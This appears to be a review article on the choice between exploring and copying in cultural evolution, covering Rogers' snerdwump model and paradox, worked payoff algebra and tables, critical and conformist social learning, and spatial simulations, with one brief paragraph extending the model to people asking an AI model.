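# Exploring or Copying: The Trade-off Between Performance and Exploration Cost in Choosing Whom to Copy

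## The choice between exploring and copying

People and other animals often have to choose among options whose quality they do not know. They can try the options themselves or copy somebody else. Trying them means losing time, effort, earnings and sometimes health. Copying usually means losing less, but the individual being copied may have learned in conditions that no longer hold, or may just have been lucky. Researchers in decision theory, game theory and cultural evolution (how knowledge and habits spread and change as individuals learn from one another) all study this choice.

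A newcomer to a stretch of coast wants to know which shellfish and plants are safe to eat. Eating a little of each and waiting is *exploration*, which means finding out how good an option is by trying it oneself. The literature mostly calls this individual or asocial learning. Eating what a neighbour eats is *copying*, or social learning, which means adopting an option because one has seen another individual use it. The neighbour is the *source*, which many writers call the model or demonstrator. *Exploration cost* is whatever the newcomer loses by trying things. For animals, Kendal, Coolen and Laland, in *Adaptive Trade-offs in the Use of Social and Personal Information*, list injury, sickness and predation, along with time and energy that could have been used for something else.

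Copying avoids most of these costs, but the copied knowledge can be wrong. It can be *stale*, meaning that it was right when the neighbour acquired it but the environment has since changed. For example, mussels that were safe last summer may be toxic after an algal bloom. *Volatility* is how often the best option changes. Copying can also mislead because of *payoff noise*, which is random variation in the payoff from the same option. A neighbour who has eaten a mildly poisonous plant and happened not to fall ill looks the same as one who has found a safe plant.

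The anthropologist Alan Rogers also started from diet in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988). Rats readily try new foods, which has helped them spread over much of the world but also means they sometimes eat poison. Rogers points out that a rat that copied an elder's diet would run less risk of poisoning but could make no use of novel foods.

### The bandit problem

The usual formal version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown average payouts and tries to win the largest total. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe the difficulty as balancing the option with the best record so far against options that might turn out better. A *restless* bandit models volatility by letting the payoffs change over time.

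In *Meta-control of social learning strategies*, Yaman, Bredeche and colleagues (2021) give each explorer a running estimate of each option's payoff. After each choice, the estimate for the chosen option moves a fifth of the way towards the payoff just received. The explorer takes the option with the highest estimate 90% of the time and picks at random the other 10%. With two options, half of the random picks land on the worse one, so even an explorer who already knows which option is better chooses the wrong one 5% of the time. These errors bring no benefit if the environment never changes, but in a changing environment the random picks let the explorer discover that the other option has become better.

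The food example fits the same mould. Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, simulates foragers who meet one mushroom after another and either eat or discard it. An edible mushroom adds one point of health, a poisonous one takes a point away, and discarding does neither. A forager learns from experience only by eating. It starts with five points and dies when its health drops below zero, and since each round also costs a little health, five poisonous mushrooms at the start are enough to kill it. (The simulation is a *contextual* bandit, meaning that the right choice depends on features of the mushroom, such as its colour.)

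Exploration can be costly even without danger or a fee, because an option chosen at random is usually mediocre. In *Interactive Restless Multi-armed Bandit Game and Swarm Intelligence Effect* (2015), an explorer inspects several randomly chosen options at once and learns the best of them. The number it can inspect determines the exploration cost, and the more it can inspect, the less there is to gain from copying.

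### How old can information be and still be worth copying?

Rogers built a model simple enough to answer this with a line of algebra. The environment is in one of two states, and each state has one right behaviour. An individual gets w + b for the right behaviour and w − b for the wrong one, where w is a baseline. Exploring always reveals the right behaviour but uses up a share c of the benefit b, so over and above the baseline an explorer earns

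b(1 − c).

A copier pays nothing but gets information that somebody acquired τ periods ago. In each period there is a chance u that something disturbs the environment, after which either state is equally likely. If no disturbance has happened in τ periods, which has probability (1 − u)^τ, the copied behaviour is still right and earns b. If one has happened, the copied behaviour is as likely to be wrong as right, and the gains and losses cancel. On average, then, copying earns

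b(1 − u)^τ.

Copying is better as long as the second quantity is larger than the first, that is, as long as

τ < ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − u).

With b = 1, c = 0.3 and u = 0.1, the limit is about 3.4 periods. Copying information that is three periods old yields 0.729, against 0.7 for exploring, so it is worth copying. At four periods, copying yields 0.656 and the individual should explore.

The limit moves a great deal with both quantities:

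| Chance of disturbance per period (u) | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.5 periods | 35.5 periods | 69.0 periods |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

When c and u are equal, the limit is one period. Copiers in this model learn from the previous generation, so their information is at least one period old, and copying can be better than exploring only if the cost of exploration is greater than the loss from volatility in one period. If copying also has a cost, a share s of the benefit, the limit is lower. With s = 0.1, it drops from 3.4 periods to 2.4 in the worked example.

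The model assumes that a disturbance leaves both states equally likely, so stale information is worthless on average but not harmful. This favours copying, because outdated advice, about food for example, can be worse than no advice. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, instead assume that the environment has a very large number of possible states and that any change makes all previously right behaviour wrong. If we combine this assumption with Rogers' payoffs, so that a copier who acts on outdated information loses b, the value of copying becomes b(2(1 − u)^τ − 1), and the limit in the worked example falls to about 1.5 periods. The break-even point therefore depends on how much a wrong choice harms the chooser as well as on how often the environment changes.

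### What the copier cannot see

The algebra assumes that τ is known, but a copier rarely knows how old the information is. The neighbour on the coast may have tested the mussels last week or ten years ago. Copying can still earn more than exploring when the average age is past the limit, because the value of information falls quickly at first and more slowly later. Suppose information is equally likely to be one or six periods old. Its average age is 3.5 periods, which is past the limit of 3.4, but copying earns 0.716 on average, compared with 0.7 for exploring.

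A copier might look for clues to τ, and an obvious one is how old the source is. It points both ways. Older individuals have had more time to fall out of date, but they have also survived, which counts for something if bad choices kill. Deffner and McElreath work out which effect wins in a population that grows slowly and in which only the young learn. Let p be the chance that a young individual acquires the right behaviour, and σ the survival rate of those with the wrong behaviour divided by that of those with the right one. Older individuals are then more often right than younger ones if

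p < 1 − u/(1 − σ).

With u = 0.1 and σ = 0.8, the old are therefore better guides only if fewer than half of the young learn correctly. Even so, "copy the old" is not a safe rule. In their simulations of a changing environment, a strong preference for older sources evolved only when copying was error-prone. A preference for the young evolved when change was frequent, but not so frequent that exploring took over.

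Luck is a separate problem that fresh information does not solve. Suppose the payoffs of two options are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the better option's average is one standard deviation higher. If one individual uses each option, the user of the poorer one earns more in about 24% of rounds. If nine individuals use the poorer option and only one uses the better, a user of the poorer option earns the most in about two-thirds of rounds, because nine users have nine chances to get a lucky payoff.

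The source may also have copied. τ is one if the neighbour explored last period and two if the neighbour copied somebody who explored the period before, and every further link adds at least one more. With the numbers used above, a chain of four is already too long. An observer can't tell the length of the chain from the neighbour's behaviour, since ten people eating the same mussels may represent ten separate tests or only one. Because each link adds delay, copying also loses value as more of the population copies, which is the starting point of Rogers' population model.

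The model leaves out one advantage of copying. Its explorers always find the right behaviour, so a copier gains nothing from the source's judgement. Real sources have often tried several behaviours and kept the best. Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues, in *Cognitive culture*, warn that copied information may be "outdated, misleading or inappropriate", but they also observe that individuals typically perform the most rewarding behaviour they know. Even someone who copies at random therefore draws on behaviours that others have already selected, unlike someone who explores at random.

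### When to copy, and whom

The break-even calculation shows whether copying beats exploring on average at a given exploration cost and volatility. An individual that can do both must also decide when to do each and whom to copy. Kendal and colleagues use Laland's 2004 distinction between "when" and "who" strategies to organise the evidence on animals. "When" strategies, such as "copy when exploring is costly" and "copy when uncertain", specify the circumstances in which an individual copies, while "who" strategies, such as "copy the most successful" and "copy the majority", specify the source. The two decisions affect each other, because an individual that can pick out well-informed sources gets fresher and better information, and so has reason to copy in circumstances where a less discerning one should explore.

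The break-even predicts that copying should increase with c, and an experiment with guppies that Kendal and colleagues describe comes close to testing this directly. The fish learned from experience that only one of two coloured feeders ever held food. To reach it, they had to swim behind an opaque screen, out of sight of the shoal, which is dangerous for a small fish. Some of them then watched other guppies feeding at the feeder that had always been empty. When the experimenters baited both feeders and released the fish, those that had watched went to the shoal's feeder, against their own experience. Guppies that had seen no demonstration also avoided the screen, so the choice of feeder alone does not show copying, but those that had watched reached the shoal's feeder faster. In an earlier version with no screen, guppies given the same conflicting evidence stuck to what they had learned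 themselves. The screen raised the cost of using one's own knowledge, not the cost of acquiring it, but the same reasoning covers both.

Galef and Whiskin let rats smell on a companion's breath which of two unfamiliar foods it had eaten, then offered them both foods in an exposed place, in some cases with cats nearby. They expected the frightened rats to copy more, but the rats copied less. Kendal and colleagues reply that the danger lay in crossing open ground to reach the food, and that both foods were in the same spot, so the cats did not raise the cost of finding out which food was better. This reply fits the algebra, where c is the cost of finding out and not danger in general, but it came after the result and would need its own test.

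In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025) count at least 26 copying strategies that researchers have documented. Modelers mainly study two: *success-based copying*, which means copying the individual with the highest observed payoff, and *conformist copying*, which means copying the most common choice. In Yaman and colleagues' version, a success-based copier takes whatever the top earner chose a fixed number of rounds earlier, and a conformist takes whatever most individuals chose in that round. Because of this delay, both copiers may act on outdated information.

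Much of the evolutionary literature uses "conformist" in a second sense, for a copier who adopts a common behaviour with a probability higher than the share of the population that already has it. If 60% of the people on the coast eat mussels, somebody who copies a random person eats mussels with probability 0.6. A conformist in this sense does so with a probability above 0.6, and one who strictly follows the majority always does.

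The two rules need different information. A success-based copier has to see both what others do and what they earn, and when payoffs are noisy, one lucky result can decide whom it copies. A conformist can ignore payoffs but has to observe enough individuals to identify the majority. If 60% of people eat mussels, a newcomer who watches three people at random will identify the majority correctly only about 65% of the time. Simulations usually assume that copiers already have the information they need. Taylor-Davies acknowledges that the simulated copiers identify the majority or the fittest individual without error, whereas real ones would have to judge competence from noisy, delayed cues or find enough individuals to observe.

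The number of separate trials behind a majority also limits how informative it is. People seem to take some account of this. Kendal, Boogert and colleagues, in *Social Learning Strategies*, cite evidence that willingness to conform depends on whether the sources got their information independently or from each other.

Sometimes the situation determines which copying rule a learner can use. Rendell and colleagues give the example of a farmer whose neighbours are all planting potatoes. The farmer can see now what most neighbours are planting, but will not know for months how much potatoes will earn compared with another crop. This season, the farmer can therefore copy the majority but not the most successful neighbours.

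## What happens when everyone may copy: Rogers' model

The break-even rule treats the age of copied information as given, but in a population that age depends on how many others are copying. Rogers' 1988 model shows how this dependence affects the payoff from copying and how many individuals end up copying.

Rogers invented a species, the snerdwump, for the model. Its environment and payoffs are the same as in the break-even calculation, with one period equal to one generation. Both states are equally likely after a disturbance, so half of all disturbances change nothing. With u = 0.1, the right behaviour therefore changes about once in twenty generations. Each snerdwump inherits one of two ways of learning, exploring or copying. Explorers earn w + b(1 − c), as before. Copiers do what a random member of the previous generation did, whether that member was an explorer or a copier.

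### How old the copied information is

Let p be the share of the population that copies. With probability 1 − p the source explored, and the information is one generation old. With probability p the source was a copier too, and took its behaviour from a random member of the generation before. That individual explored with probability 1 − p, so the information is two generations old with probability p(1 − p). Every further step back multiplies the probability by another p. The chance that the information is τ generations old is therefore

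p^(τ − 1)(1 − p).

This is a geometric distribution, like the number of tosses needed to get the first head from a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − p. Its average is 1/(1 − p), so copied information is on average two generations old if half the population copies and ten generations old if nine in ten copy.

Information of age τ is worth b(1 − u)^τ on average, as before. Weighting this by the probability of each age and adding up gives

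b(1 − p)(1 − u) × [1 + p(1 − u) + p²(1 − u)² + …].

Each term in the brackets is p(1 − u) times the one before, so the series adds up to 1/(1 − p(1 − u)). Once the copying cost s is included, a copier earns

w + b(1 − s)(1 − p)(1 − u)/(1 − p(1 − u)).

The sum runs over the whole past, so p has to stay roughly constant for a long time. Rogers justifies this by assuming that p changes only through genetic evolution, which is much slower than the spread of behaviour by copying.

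### How many end up copying

A lone copier among explorers earns b(1 − s)(1 − u) above the baseline. Copying can therefore spread from rarity if

(1 − u)(1 − s) > 1 − c,

which for free copying simply means c > u. As p rises, the copier's payoff falls, and at p = 1 it reaches the baseline, because nobody is checking the environment any more. Natural selection increases whichever type earns more, so the share of copiers settles where the two payoffs are equal:

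p = 1 − (1 − c)u/((1 − u)(c − s)).

With b = 1, c = 0.3, s = 0 and u = 0.1, this gives 74% copiers. The table shows payoffs above the baseline for these values as copying spreads.

| Share copying | Average age of copied information | Copier earns | Explorer earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 1.0 generations | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
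| 50% | 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 3.9 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

At the equilibrium, copied information is on average 3.9 generations old, which is past the break-even age of 3.4. But about 45% of copiers get information that is at most two generations old, and their gains offset the losses of copiers at the end of very long chains.

If the exploration cost rises to c = 0.5 and the rest is unchanged, 89% copy and everyone's payoff is 0.5. If the environment becomes less stable, with u = 0.2 and c back at 0.3, only 42% copy, but the payoff remains 0.7. Adding a copying cost of s = 0.1 to the original example lowers the share of copiers to 61% and also leaves the payoff at 0.7. So as long as both types are present, environmental stability and the copying cost affect only how many individuals copy. The exploration cost also affects the payoff, and it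 does so equally for copiers and explorers, even though copiers never incur it. When that cost rises, more individuals copy, until the payoff from copying falls to the now lower payoff from exploring.

### Why the average does not rise

An explorer's payoff doesn't depend on what anyone else does, while a copier's payoff falls as the number of copiers grows. If both types persist, their payoffs must be equal, so both must get what explorers got when there were no copiers. This result is called *Rogers' paradox*, because copying takes less effort than exploring and spreads through the population, yet the average payoff ends up the same as it would have been without copying.

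Rogers' paradox is a paradox only in a loose sense. Kharratzadeh, Montrey and colleagues (2015), in *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners*, call it "not strictly paradoxical", and Deffner and McElreath say that it merely violates many researchers' intuitions.

In the worked example, a copier saves the exploration cost of 0.3, but 15% of copiers have the wrong behaviour and each of these loses 2b. The average loss per copier is therefore 0.3, which cancels the saving. The population also matches its environment less well, because 89% of its members behave correctly, compared with 100% if everyone explored.

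*Does Culture Evolve?*, a set of course notes with code that redraws Rogers' graph, points out that average fitness rises while copiers are few and returns to its starting level at the equilibrium. In the example, the average peaks at 0.76 when about 47% of the population copies. A population that could fix its share of copiers would stop there. But at that point a copier has a fitness of 0.83 and an explorer 0.70, so copying continues to spread until the gain in average fitness is gone.

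This is *free-riding*, which means using what others' exploration reveals without bearing its cost. Kameda and Nakanishi, in *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, compare a group's knowledge to a public good, because only the explorer bears the cost of finding something out but everyone can use the result. They also compare free-riding to the "producer–scrounger" problem in animals that feed in groups, where some search for food and others eat what the searchers find. Scrounging works well when most of the group are producers and badly when most are scroungers, so the two strategies end up coexisting.

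Seen this way, the result is unsurprising. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, compare copying to cheating on a test, because you do as well as the person you copy from without studying. If that is copying's only benefit, they argue, a population gets no better at adapting to its environment. They are replying to evolutionary psychologists who held that copying helps humans adapt because it spreads the effort of each discovery over everyone who uses it. Boyd and colleagues object that this takes the supply of discoveries for granted, when fewer individuals make discoveries as copying spreads. On their account, copying raises the average only if it also makes the population better at producing useful information. They add that the result is much the same when copiers are related to the individuals they copy.

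### What Rogers used the model to argue

Rogers developed the model as part of the dispute over sociobiology, the attempt to explain social behaviour, including that of humans, by natural selection. Critics held that biology constrains culture too weakly to matter. Defenders replied that if culture made people behave in ways that reduced their fitness, natural selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture, so behaviour should tend to enhance fitness however people acquire it. Both sides presented their premise as a general truth, so Rogers needed only one counterexample to refute each, and could use an imaginary species to provide it.

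Snerdwump culture evolves by natural selection but leaves average fitness unchanged. The evolution of a capacity for culture therefore does not show that it is adaptive, in the sense of raising the population's average fitness. Franz and Nunn (2009) note in *Rapid evolution of social learning* that biologists more often use "adaptive" for differences between individuals. In that sense, copying has an advantage in the model while it is rare.

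To find out how strongly selection constrains culture, Rogers calculated the correlation between behaviour and environment. It would be 1 if everyone always behaved appropriately and 0 if behaviour had nothing to do with the environment. Where copying evolves, it comes to

r = (1 − c)/((1 − u)(1 − s)).

In the worked example, r is 0.78, but it falls to 0.56 with c = 0.5 and to 0.11 with c = 0.9. It is always above zero, so selection constrains snerdwump culture to some degree. But the constraint almost disappears when exploring is very costly, so neither side's premise holds in general.

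Rogers then suggested where each side might be right, but warned readers to be sceptical. The Aché, foragers in eastern Paraguay, choose their prey much as a model without culture predicts. This would make sense if the supply of different foods changes too fast for tradition to be a good guide. Hunting techniques are easier to copy than to work out, and they go out of date slowly, so a model without culture should predict them poorly.

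Rogers still took human culture to be adaptive and concluded that the model must leave out the reason. The paper lists four possibilities: successful individuals might be more likely to be copied, learners might favour beneficial behaviours, individuals might improve on what they have copied, and they might decide whether to copy based on the information they have.

### Which assumptions the result depends on

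Copiers who choose their sources well do better than copiers who choose at random, but this alone does not raise the average payoff. Rogers points out that the shape of the copiers' payoff curve doesn't matter, as long as it starts above the explorers' payoff, falls as copying spreads and ends below it. Better sources raise the curve, so it meets the explorers' payoff at a higher share of copiers, but the explorers' payoff stays the same. To raise the average, selective copying has to make exploration more productive or allow copiers to manage without explorers.

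This happens in Deffner and McElreath's model, where individuals of different ages live side by side. If the right behaviour improves survival, older individuals are more often right, and copiers benefit. In one comparison, with the population's growth rate held roughly constant, 98% copied when the right behaviour improved survival, compared with 38% when it improved only fertility. Fitness in the model was still no higher than in a population of explorers.

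The curves need not cross if the environment never changes. *Model 18*, part of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, simulates 10,000 individuals. Explorers find the right behaviour only half the time, and each generation there is a 10% chance that everything previously right becomes wrong. About 80% of individuals end up copying, and the average payoff fluctuates around the explorers' level, dropping after each change and then recovering. Without environmental change, copiers take over almost completely and the average payoff clearly exceeds the explorers'.

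Rogers' copiers also draw on the whole population, whereas real ones mostly copy whoever is nearby. Deffner and McElreath describe a simulation by Luke Rendell and others in which individuals learn from neighbours on a grid. Copying sometimes raised the average payoff, but it could also spread while lowering that average. Copiers at the edge of a cluster do well because they have explorers next to them, so the cluster can grow even though copiers as a whole do worse than explorers.

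Fixing each snerdwump as an explorer or a copier for life makes little difference. If every individual instead copied with probability p and explored otherwise, sources would have explored with the same probability as before and the equations would stay the same. It does matter that the choice doesn't depend on anything the individual knows. In simulations by Kameda and Nakanishi, populations whose members can switch selectively between exploring and copying outperform populations of explorers over a broad range of conditions.

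A more serious challenge concerns the assumption that p changes slowly. Franz and Nunn dropped this assumption and let the share of each type grow or shrink every generation in proportion to its payoff. Explorers then multiply after an environmental change, because hardly anyone has the right behaviour to copy, and copiers spread once that behaviour is common again. The population thus explores mainly when it needs to, and its average payoff rises above the explorers' level, by up to 120% when the benefit b is ten times the baseline payoff. The gain is at most about 15% when b equals the baseline, and almost vanishes when b is a tenth of the baseline. It also shrinks if the environment changes often or if the exploration cost is very low or very high. This probably explains why *Model 18*, which also updates the types every generation, shows no clear gain when the environment changes every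 ten generations on average.

Rogers' result is a good approximation when the mix of explorers and copiers changes slowly compared with the environment. That may often be true of inherited ways of learning, although Franz and Nunn doubt it for species that live in stable environments and gain a lot from learning. It is less obviously true of people, who can change how they learn within a lifetime.

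Besides saving cost, copying may raise the chance of acquiring a useful skill. *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) models a case in which explorers often fail to acquire the skill, and somebody who can watch a skilled individual is more likely to get it. Suppose exploring succeeds half the time, the environment changes with probability 0.1 per generation, and copying costs as much as exploring. A copier who observes one individual then outdoes explorers whatever the mix of types, provided that the ability to copy costs less than 22.5% of the skill's value. Unlike snerdwumps, these copiers also explore when they find nobody with the skill to copy. According to the paper's formula, that fallback lets them outdo explorers even if exploring always succeeds and copying merely saves cost. The claim that saving cost can't raise the average therefore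 applies to copiers who cannot tell when copying has failed.

Finally, every snerdwump in the model has the same exploration cost. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, relaxes this assumption in a version of the model where people either find things out themselves or ask an AI model trained on what people and earlier models have written. With equal costs, Rogers' result carries over. People rely on the AI model until its answers are right with probability 1 − c, at which point asking and finding out have the same payoff. Le then spreads costs evenly between 0 and 0.6, which keeps the average at 0.3. The AI model's accuracy settles at 0.81, people with costs below 0.19 continue to find things out themselves, and the average payoff is 0.84, compared with 0.70 if nobody could ask. People who still explore get the same payoff as they would if nobody could ask, so the whole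 gain goes to people with costs above 0.19. Somebody with a cost of 0.6, for example, gets 0.81 instead of 0.40.

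## Models in which copiers are selective

Rogers' copiers adopt the behavior of a random source and keep it whether or not it works. Better sources alone would not raise the average payoff. According to Deffner and McElreath, copying raises the average only if it makes exploration more accurate or less costly. Some models of selective copying meet this condition. In others, the copiers do not need explorers, and in quite a few the average payoff does not change.

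### Copying first and exploring if that fails

One selective strategy is critical social learning, in which a learner copies first and explores only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed it in *Critical social learning*. Boyd and Richerson's copiers, who explored when they found nobody with the skill, were an early version.

Let q be the chance that copying produces the right behaviour and z the chance that exploring does. The right behaviour is worth 1 and the wrong one nothing, and c and s are the costs of exploring and copying, as before. An explorer earns z − c and a pure copier q − s. A critical learner pays for copying every time and, with probability 1 − q, goes on to explore. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved*, write out its payoff, which with these simplifications is

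q + (1 − q)(z − c) − s.

This is more than a pure copier earns whenever z > c, that is, whenever exploring is worth its cost. It is more than an explorer earns if

q(1 − z + c) > s.

The left side is the gain from a successful copy, which saves the exploration cost c and avoids the chance 1 − z that exploring would have failed. If copying is free, critical learners beat explorers as long as there is anything right to copy. This fits Enquist and colleagues' finding that critical learning always did better than pure copying and usually better than exploring. In their model, other strategies could displace it only if copying was very inaccurate, the environment was very volatile, or copying was much costlier than exploring. The first two conditions make q small, and the third makes s large.

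For a numerical case, take the values in *Model 18*: exploring works half the time and costs 0.2, copying is free, and each generation there is a 10% chance that everything previously right becomes wrong. An explorer earns 0.30. A single critical learner among explorers copies the right behaviour with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and earns 0.615. As critical learners spread, sources are right more often, because those who copied badly have tried again. Once everyone is a critical learner, the share with the right behaviour settles at

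z/(1 − (1 − u)(1 − z)) = 0.91,

and the average payoff at 0.87, nearly three times what explorers earn. (The formula in the appendix of *Model 18* would give 0.85. It lets critical learners explore only after an environmental change and forgets those whose source was already wrong.)

The payoff from copying rises as copying spreads, whereas in Rogers' model it falls. The cost of a single trial stays the same, but only 18% of individuals need one. If exploring always worked but cost 0.3, only 10% would need a trial in the long run, and the average payoff would be 0.97, compared with 0.70 for explorers.

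### Being able to tell

All of this assumes that the learner recognises a bad result. Rendell and colleagues state explicitly that their learners know when a behaviour does not fit the environment, though not which behaviour would. This assumption is reasonable for a fish hook, but less so for a crop that takes months to ripen or a food that does its harm slowly.

Suppose critical learners notice only some of their failed copies and keep the rest. With the same numbers as before, a population of critical learners would end up as follows.

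| Failed copies noticed | Share with the right behaviour | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| all | 91% | 0.87 |
| half | 77% | 0.74 |
| one in five | 53% | 0.51 |
| one in ten | 34% | 0.33 |
| none | 0% | 0.00 |

Learners need to notice only about 9% of their failures to keep explorers, who earn 0.30, out of the population. If they notice fewer, explorers can return, and Rogers' result holds again.

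False alarms, in which learners reject a good behaviour, do more damage than failures to notice a bad one. Payoff noise causes both mistakes, since a bad behaviour sometimes turns out well and a good one badly. If learners notice 80% of bad copies and never reject a good one, the average is 0.83. If they also reject 20% of the good ones, it drops to 0.65, because exploring lowers their payoff and often leaves them with a worse behaviour, which others then copy.

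### Exploring first, and improving on what one has copied

The order can also be reversed. A *conditional* social learner explores first and copies only if that fails. In the simplified setting above, copying first is the better order when

qc > sz,

in other words, when copying yields more successes per unit of cost than exploring. As Ehn and Laland (2012), in *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning*, point out, Enquist and colleagues found copying first clearly superior, while Rendell and colleagues found a broad range of conditions in which exploring first was better. The second group had added environments that differ from place to place, which makes copying less reliable. They had also let nearly right behaviour earn something. A conditional learner whose exploring fails falls back on a copied behaviour that is often a near miss, whereas a critical learner whose exploring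 fails is left with a random one. In their simulations copying first typically became the better order once exploring cost about ten times as much as copying.

"Satisfactory" is also harder to define when a solution can always be improved. A stone will do as an axe, but one can sharpen it, drill a hole in it and fit a handle. Ehn and Laland model this as a series of improvements that each add the same amount to the payoff. In one of their examples, an explorer achieves each successive improvement with probability 0.85, and so makes 5.7 improvements on average, wherever it starts. Exploring is then worth as much to somebody who has copied a finished axe as to somebody who has copied a bare stone. No copy is therefore good enough to stop at, and evolution raises the learner's standard without limit.

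The remaining learner always copies and then always explores, and it earns the sum of what a pure copier and a pure explorer would earn. The average still rises, but now because exploration starts from a higher point rather than because there is less of it. Ehn and Laland consider diminishing returns more realistic. If each step adds less than the last, there can again be a point where exploring further isn't worth the cost.

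Kharratzadeh and colleagues also get a higher average by letting individuals both explore and copy. Their learners have limited cognitive resources and face a more complex environment, and the gain comes from hybrids that can specialise.

### Copying the neighbours

Rendell and colleagues simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Individuals reproduced with a probability equal to their payoff, and each offspring replaced the occupant of another cell. When offspring could land anywhere and copiers could copy anyone, the results were close to Rogers'. When offspring and copying were both confined to the neighbourhood, copiers could take over almost completely, and the average payoff fell below the explorers' level, in some conditions almost to zero.

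The same paper tests the two restrictions separately. Restricting only the choice of sources to neighbours changed nothing, while restricting only where offspring settle reproduced part of the effect. The main reason is that local settlement confines competition to the edges of the copiers' clusters, where copiers do well. An explorer that arises by mutation inside a cluster does not spread, because its neighbours immediately copy its discovery without incurring the exploration cost.

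In another version, survival also depended on payoff. When payoff had a weak effect on survival, copiers took over and the population shrank to a stable size. When the effect was strong, copiers spread until the population died out.

Local copying raised the average in one set of conditions, when there were only ten possible environmental states and exploring cost about half the maximum payoff or more. Having few states helps because a wrong behaviour is then often close to the right one and still earns something. Inheritance also helps, because offspring start with their parent's behaviour and successful parents have more offspring, which makes good behaviour more common among the individuals available to copy. When the simulation gave newborns a random behaviour instead, the gain disappeared. Selection among the sources was therefore supplying some of the good behaviour that explorers supply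 in Rogers' model.

Neighbours are more valuable as sources when conditions differ from place to place. If the same behaviour is right in a neighbouring cell only 44% of the time, a lone copier among explorers gets the right behaviour with a probability of about 0.4. Copying can then spread only if exploring costs at least 0.6 of the benefit, assuming wrong behaviour earns nothing. In a uniform environment with the same volatility, a cost of 0.1 of the benefit is enough. Pure copying never got established in such patchy environments when sources and offspring were drawn from the whole grid, and local copying made up part of the loss.

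### Copying by payoff or by frequency

Kendal, Giraldeau and Laland (2009), in *The evolution of social learning rules*, compare copiers who respond to payoffs with copiers who respond to how common a behaviour is. Explorers always find the right behaviour. Copiers learn from the previous generation, and a copier with the wrong behaviour gets no benefit. Unlike in Rogers' model, a disturbance each generation makes the old behaviour useless for a fraction u of the population, while everyone else can go on using it.

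The payoff rule is crude: there is a single useful behaviour, and the chance that a copier picks it up equals its benefit b, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kendal and colleagues describe this as a simple version of the proportional imitation rule, under which the chance of copying depends on how much better the source is doing. If exploring costs 0.26 more than copying on the same scale, these copiers can spread among explorers as long as u is below 56% for b = 0.3, below 4% for b = 0.5 and below 26% for b = 1. They do worst at the intermediate benefit because the saving in cost matters more than copying accurately when the benefit is small, and they copy reliably when it is large. The rule determines how readily copiers pick up a behaviour, not which of several sources they follow, so it reveals little about success-based copying as such. The copiers coexist with explorers, and the population does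 only as well on average as the explorers do.

Frequency rules can do better. A full conformist in this model looks at three members of the previous generation and does what most of them did. If a share x of that generation has the right behaviour, the conformist picks it up with probability

3x² − 2x³.

For x = 0.9 this is 0.97, and for x = 0.1 it is 0.03. If the explorers have died out and u is 0.05, the right behaviour can hold steady at 94%. At that level, 99% of conformists see a majority with the right behaviour, and the disturbance brings the total back down to 94%. With free copying and c = 0.3, a conformist earns 0.94 and an explorer would earn 0.70. The average payoff has risen although nobody explores, because copying the majority corrects errors that random copying would pass on.

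The repair works only if u is below one in nine and enough individuals are right. At u = 0.05, if the share of individuals who are right ever drops below 56%, majorities start going wrong and the behaviour disappears. The result also depends on disturbances affecting only a few individuals at a time. If a change made everybody's behaviour wrong at once, as in *Model 18*, there would be no right majority to follow. Kendal and colleagues accept that such a catastrophe would wipe out the behaviour and shrink the population, and they expect explorers to reappear and start the process again.

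*Anti-conformists*, who adopt a behaviour less readily when most of their sample shows it, can also maintain a behaviour without explorers. They are nearly twice as likely as random copiers to pick up a rare behaviour, which keeps it from vanishing. But they reject it once it is common, so at most half of them have it at any time. They can take over the population only if exploring uses up more than half the behaviour's benefit.

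If explorers persist, average fitness returns to their level whichever rule the copiers use. Selection then favours the copying rule that can survive with the fewest explorers. Each new rule that takes over makes copying more efficient but leaves fewer explorers and fewer individuals with the right behaviour than the rule before it, and average fitness stays the same.

### Does a changing environment favour conformity?

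In such a mixed population, conformists displace random copiers if more than half of individuals have the right behaviour, and anti-conformists displace them if fewer than half do. In one of Kendal and colleagues' examples, where the extra cost of exploring over copying is 72.5% of the benefit, conformists win at u = 0.55 and anti-conformists at u = 0.35. The majority is a worse guide in the more stable environment (u = 0.35) because more individuals can live by copying there, so there are fewer explorers and the right behaviour becomes rare.

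Kendal and colleagues, Wakano and Aoki (2007) and Nakahashi (2007) all found that evolution favours weaker conformity in more stable environments. Henrich and Boyd (1998) had instead found that evolution favours conformity over a broad range of conditions, and more strongly where the environment is stable.

The main difference between these models seems to be where wrong behaviour comes from. Henrich and Boyd simulated several groups living in different surroundings and exchanging migrants. Migrants bring in behaviour that was right where they came from, but as long as they are a minority, following the local majority filters it out. This works better the longer the surroundings stay the same. Wakano and Aoki, and Nakahashi, modelled a single population in which every change creates a state that has never occurred before. After a change, only explorers have the right behaviour, so it starts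 out in the minority and conformity hinders its spread. If 10% have it, a random copier picks it up with probability 0.1, and somebody who follows the majority of three with probability 0.03. Stability makes this worse because few explorers are left when a change comes.

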